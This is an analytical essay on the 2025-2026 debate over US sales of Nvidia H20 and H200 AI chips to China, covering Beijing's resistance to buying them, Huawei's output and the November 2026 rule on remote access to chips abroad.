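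Huang would say that such counts leave out the most important factor. He told Patel that AI advances mainly through better algorithms, which can bring tenfold gains, while chips improve by about 25 percent a year. He also said that China's real advantage is its researchers. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Chinese executives have said that a shortage of it holds them back. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which covers the debate inside China, reports that Chinese supporters of buying H200s argue that the chips would speed up Chinese AI, the same reason American opponents give for not selling them.

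The critics also doubt that the sales would take much business from Huawei. IFP expects Huawei to sell everything it can make, because Chinese demand far exceeds its output and Beijing can require state bodies to buy its chips. American chips would then add to China's supply without replacing any of Huawei's. However, IFP notes that under a complete ban, Beijing might send Huawei's chips to expert labs such as DeepSeek, whose engineers would improve Huawei's software faster than government offices could. Preventing this is the most plausible way for American sales to slow Huawei, and chip counts would not measure it.

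McGuire also sees a risk for the other form of the stack argument. He found no large AI data center outside China owned by a Chinese company, and he thinks this is because Chinese firms lacked the chips to build one. With enough H200s at home, they could build in other countries and compete there with the American packages that Washington is trying to sell. McGuire's colleague Michael Horowitz thinks the contest for AI markets will go on for many years, while the military competition over Taiwan could peak much sooner. A larger market share in the 2030s would not help much in a crisis before then.

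### Whether American buyers go short

Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, so Mowshowitz concludes that each chip sold to China is one fewer for an American company. In May 2025 he suggested that the government buy any chips the controls left unsold. According to IFP, the H200 and the Blackwell chips need much of the same high-bandwidth memory, factory capacity and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory), so whenever those are scarce, making more H200s means making fewer Blackwells. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), TechInsights also expects Chinese buyers to compete directly with existing customers. It thinks Nvidia might be able to raise its prices enough to cover the government's 25 percent fee, and American customers could then pay part of it.

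The trade lawyer Thomas Howell disputes this in CSIS's *Export Controls*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, with a newer process than it uses for the H200, and the two need different memory and packaging. Howell concludes that Nvidia has no practical way to turn H200 production into Rubin production, so it can make both. He adds that the 25 percent fee gives Nvidia a reason to serve American customers first.

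Howell is persuasive about Rubin, but IFP's argument concerns Blackwell, which TSMC makes with the same 4-nanometer process as the H200. He also reports that Nvidia is prioritizing capacity for its newer chips, which suggests that the products compete for some resources. Nvidia can also sell a finished H200 to an American buyer without changing the production line. The trade-off was probably real when Trump approved the sales, and it should shrink as Nvidia moves to Rubin. Huang told Patel that the industry can clear any such bottleneck in two or three years. IFP already allows for the lost Blackwells in some of its scenarios, so the supply problem is not an additional loss beyond the ratios in the table.

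Mowshowitz discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, so his opposition to selling chips to China goes against his financial interest. By his reasoning the conflict is small, because he thinks Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere.

### Amodei's comparison and Huang's answer

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the H200 decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Patel raised a version of this comparison with Huang in April. As Patel remembered it, Amodei had likened the stack argument to Boeing boasting that it made the casings for North Korea's missiles.

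Huang called the comparison "lunacy." He said the same reasoning would apply to memory chips or even electricity, and that China can make AI chips itself. Patel answered that the United States does restrict the machines used to make the most advanced memory. He also argued that the number of chips matters, since a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

The comparison to nuclear weapons is poor because most AI chips do ordinary commercial work, and nuclear weapons have no such use. But Huang's point that China can make its own chips doesn't refute it. North Korea makes its own nuclear weapons, and that isn't a reason to sell it more. The underlying disagreement is about how much harm a given amount of extra computing power could do, and neither man offered an estimate.

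Mowshowitz favors the talks Huang proposed between American and Chinese researchers, but thinks they can't replace export controls. Nobody has worked out how to verify a promise not to use AI for hacking. Chinese labs also publish many of their models, so North Korean hackers could download them no matter what Beijing had agreed to.

The controls Amodei defends hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and may also leave more chips for American labs, which are short of computing power. But Nvidia, which Amodei was criticizing, is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

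### The race premise

Mowshowitz addresses much of his case to people who want the United States to beat China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks superintelligence could kill everyone or leave humanity with no control over its future, and that it is a mistake to put the race ahead of preventing that. But he argues that even people who do put the race first should refuse to sell China the chips. He wrote in May 2025 that the least such people could do was make a real attempt to win.

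The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this bizarre in a comment on the post. If a race to superintelligence is dangerous, he asked, why is trying to win it the least anyone can do? He thought trying to win might discourage countries from cooperating on AI. He compared Mowshowitz to the engineer in an old joke who is about to die on a faulty guillotine and points out what is wrong with it.

Another commenter, orthonormal, defended Mowshowitz's logic. Mowshowitz believes that nobody should build superintelligence soon, and that this is also a reason to keep chips from China. He can consistently tell people who want to race that their own goal also supports keeping chips from China. This addresses the charge of inconsistency, but not Ngo's worry that advice on how to win makes racing seem more reasonable.

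Mowshowitz's point about supply weakens the safety case for the controls. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip kept from China goes to someone else, probably an American lab. The controls then slow Chinese developers and speed up American ones, with little effect on the total computing power available for building dangerous systems. That helps people who want America to win, but is much less useful to those who want everyone to slow down. A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, mentioned an argument that would partly restore the safety case. With the hardware in Western hands, governments could more easily enforce a ban on the most dangerous AI research if they ever agreed to one. Ruthenis thought the argument was solid, but would still give up easier enforcement for a few more years before such AI arrives.

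## What happened when the H20 and H200 were offered to China

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Chinese firms had built AI systems around the H20, and ETO notes that the halt came without warning. In July the administration reversed its decision, and in August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from them.

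The H20's fast memory makes it good at running finished models, but it is weak at training large ones. Both sides of the American debate based predictions on this. Sacks expected the sales to deny Huawei a captive home market, and Lutnick expected them to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents expected Chinese companies to use the chips to serve many more customers. A 2026 Asia Society essay still makes that case, arguing that a company expanding abroad needs many decent chips more than it needs the newest ones.

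Neither prediction was tested much, because the Chinese government intervened. The same month that Washington reversed itself, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. State media warned that foreign chips could allow surveillance or a remote shutdown, and in August the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* asked how China could trust Nvidia without proof of security. Officials also told companies to stop buying, and by October Nvidia was selling no AI chips in China.

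Nvidia's market share in China reached zero while Washington was willing to license the H20 and Beijing was telling companies not to buy it. This complicates Huang's claim that American controls caused the fall from 95 percent.

### The terms of the H200 sales

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the details in January, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny any application to sell such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips, including the H200, that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

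The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

The testing requirement helps the government collect its 25 percent. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must enter the United States for testing, so Washington can charge an import tariff before they go on to China. CNAS suggests that this may be a way around the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

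CNAS also explains the cap of about 890,000 chips. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, roughly 85 percent of them to American customers, so China could buy up to half as many as those customers had, or 850,000. AMD's MI325X, which also qualifies, makes up the rest. CNAS considered the safeguards almost unenforceable, partly because Chinese cloud companies would have to report on customers their own government might want to protect. The sales that followed were too small to test that judgment much.

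### How many chips arrived

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP. That was over twice what the cap allowed. But CNAS reports that Chinese customs authorities told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that officials told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. ETO reports that Beijing then authorized 400,000 for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but that the companies had not placed purchase orders under those approvals. Beijing also considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of domestic chips with each order. The U.S. State Department held up licenses in early February by pressing for tighter terms and a security review.

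By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the quantity shipped was "trivial." The first sizable deliveries came soon afterward. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips that summer. Their American licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

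By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Meanwhile, buyers on the mainland's unofficial market were paying more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That is a small amount, given that Huang valued the market at $50 billion a year. Those sales can't include most of the Hong Kong stockpile, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 each. Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of those chips as sales.

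On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain the halt, but politics may also have contributed. Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 decision, had resigned the week before. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

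### Whether Beijing let its companies become dependent

The China form of the argument works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies stay on American technology, and Beijing did not allow this at the scale Huang wanted. ETO's survey of Chinese state media and policy commentary helps explain why. Many of the writers accept Huang's account of how lock-in works and treat it as a reason to refuse the chips. They feared the outcome Lutnick described in his "addicted" remark in July 2025. That same month, a *People's Daily* interview warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and urged China to build its own tools for developers.

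Chinese commentators also doubted that the supply would last. *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not restore trust after Washington's erratic decisions. The H20 halt was their best example. Huang could fairly say that the halt shows the harm export controls do, since a supplier that had never cut China off would have been easier to trust. But steady American policy would not answer another Chinese objection, that Nvidia would take customers from domestic chipmakers just when they need orders and experience. Beijing is spending as much as $70 billion to subsidize those chipmakers, according to ETO.

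By July 2026, Beijing was rationing H200s. Officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. This fits Mowshowitz's view that Beijing will allow only Nvidia sales that help China. It is only a partial defeat for Huang, because the developers who train China's best models would keep using CUDA. But a growing AI industry keeps needing more chips for inference, and Beijing wants those orders to go to Chinese firms.

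The companies themselves still want Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The order could reflect attachment to CUDA, or a shortage so severe that companies buy whatever they can get.

Huang's prediction about developers remains untested, because in these two years Chinese developers could not buy good Nvidia chips freely or expect to keep buying them. Washington interrupted H20 sales, Beijing discouraged them, and both governments held up the H200. Beijing's refusal is still evidence against the policy, because any future administration that tries large, steady sales will need Beijing's permission.

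### The pace of Chinese chipmaking

Huang says the controls energized Chinese chipmakers, while supporters say the controls held China back. Neither side can show that the sales themselves had much effect on chip output. The H20 was off the market for about three months before Washington agreed to allow sales again, and few H200s reached China. For most of this period, American restrictions and Chinese discouragement were both pushing buyers toward Huawei, so it is hard to separate their effects.

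Estimates of Huawei's output are also too rough to reveal a modest change. For 2026, CNAS cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's forecast of 300,000 Ascend 910C chips and Bloomberg's forecast of 700,000 chips, including 100,000 of a newer model. CNAS averages the two and calculates that this output would match the computing power of about 390,000 H200s. McGuire's high estimate for the same year was two million chips.

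The SemiAnalysis forecast is low because it assumes that Huawei will run short of high-bandwidth memory. If so, the memory shortage would limit how many chips Huawei can make whether or not Nvidia sells in China. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment would then affect Huawei's output more than any decision about the H20 or H200. Over time, revenue from customers who would otherwise buy Nvidia chips could pay for more factories, as Huang and ITIF expect, although the subsidies make that money less critical.

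The Asia Society essay argues that Beijing has wanted its own chip industry since 2014, so the controls did not create that ambition. It says that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, spends an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC to make comparable chips and reportedly gets only about a third as many working ones from each wafer. It also describes labs short of computing power, including Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that limited new subscriptions to its coding service to 20 percent of their earlier daily level because its servers could not keep up. The essay advocates tighter controls, but Zhipu is unlikely to have turned away paying customers to make a political point. These examples are better evidence that scarce chips slowed China's AI companies than that the controls slowed its chipmakers.

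Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers, but Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, as Huang says. Epoch AI attributes the gap to Huawei making far fewer chips than Nvidia and to its best chips using energy less efficiently. This is a problem for Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power.

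Huawei has nevertheless begun to replace Nvidia in running Chinese models (inference), though the leading labs still seem to want Nvidia chips for training them. In December 2026 DeepSeek reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's H800, an earlier chip made for China, for its V3 and R1 models. Those models are almost two years old, but DeepSeek was also among the companies Beijing reportedly cleared to buy H200s for training in 2026. Alibaba has introduced its own chip, the Zhenwu 810E, for both training and inference.

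### Chinese models on American chips

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The United States has more Nvidia chips than any other country, so these cases count against the idea, often implied by supporters of the stack argument, that chips and models spread together. If American companies with easy access to American chips and models choose Chinese models, there is little reason to expect that selling chips to Indonesia or Brazil will make companies there choose American ones.

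Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern among researchers and programmers. American and Chinese researchers refer to Chinese open models at roughly comparable rates. Developers in both countries took up new models about equally fast, although growth leveled off sooner in the United States. Yet Chinese models are almost absent from American patents, which often name ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models commercially more than they admit in legal documents. That is plausible, but the size of the gap can't be measured from patents.

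The same study points to a possible drawback of the controls. Around major American policy announcements, including new export controls, programmers made more copies of language-model code to adapt. The average rise was 0.143 copies per project each week for projects associated with China and 0.012 for American ones. Jin and colleagues suggest that uncertain access to American technology made open models more attractive in China. If they are right, the controls helped produce the free models that now compete with American ones around the world. But they show only an association, and the Chinese government was promoting open-source software before the chip controls began.

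None of this tests Huang's warning that popular Chinese models will lead buyers to choose Chinese hardware. DeepSeek built its best-known models on Nvidia chips, so they suited the hardware most foreign users already had. A fairer test would be a leading model that runs best on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek moved toward this in December, when it published the code it uses to run models on Ascend. Other Ascend owners can now use that code, but there are still few outside China.

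### The November 2026 rule on remote access

While Washington and Beijing argued over chips going into China, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. BIS took the view in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia has needed a license to buy advanced chips, a requirement BIS restated in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But the subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company that owned them.

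The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of that gap by regulating the supply of chips to data centers. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. At 15,832 TPP per H200, the threshold is about 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight. That is enough for a modest AI service, but training a leading model takes thousands. ByteDance's delivery of 10,000 H200s in the summer was about 13 times the threshold.

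Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers count as one if they share work and data as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the threshold just by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several of them. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it receives the chips. Operators already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that pick videos or products, is exempt.

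The combined policy is odd because ByteDance could get an American license to install H200s in China, yet a Malaysian company would also need a license to rent ByteDance a thousand of the same chips. If the Malaysian company rented them out without one, it could lose its chip supply. Requiring a license for rentals makes more sense for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States will not let Nvidia sell to China but which Chinese companies could use abroad.

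The same rule added the license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that US-based companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, and that BIS may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

The timing was partly due to a scandal. Huang had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to the company, and President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump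 administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and that the United States is still committed to spreading American technology around the world.

The rule exposes a problem with using chip counts to support the third-country form of the argument. Sacks's measure counts an Nvidia chip in Malaysia toward the American share of world compute even if a Chinese lab is renting it. Some of the demand in Southeast Asia came from Chinese labs renting chips, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much. Without these customers, the remaining sales will better indicate how many local governments and companies want American AI for themselves.

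The exemption also favors American cloud services over the sale of chips to local owners, since an American company can build a data center in Thailand without waiting for a license that a Thai company would need. This suits Mowshowitz's preference for whole systems and gives Washington more control over who uses the chips. It is less attractive to a government that already worries about depending on American providers and therefore wants its own computing power.

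Buyers felt the effects within days. Singapore began studying a rule that could end the region's data center boom (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Dell, Supermicro and other server makers were reportedly told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). The disruption will be brief if the licenses come quickly. Otherwise, companies there will have the motive to switch that Huang and Sacks warned about in 2025, although many couldn't switch until Huawei had chips to spare.
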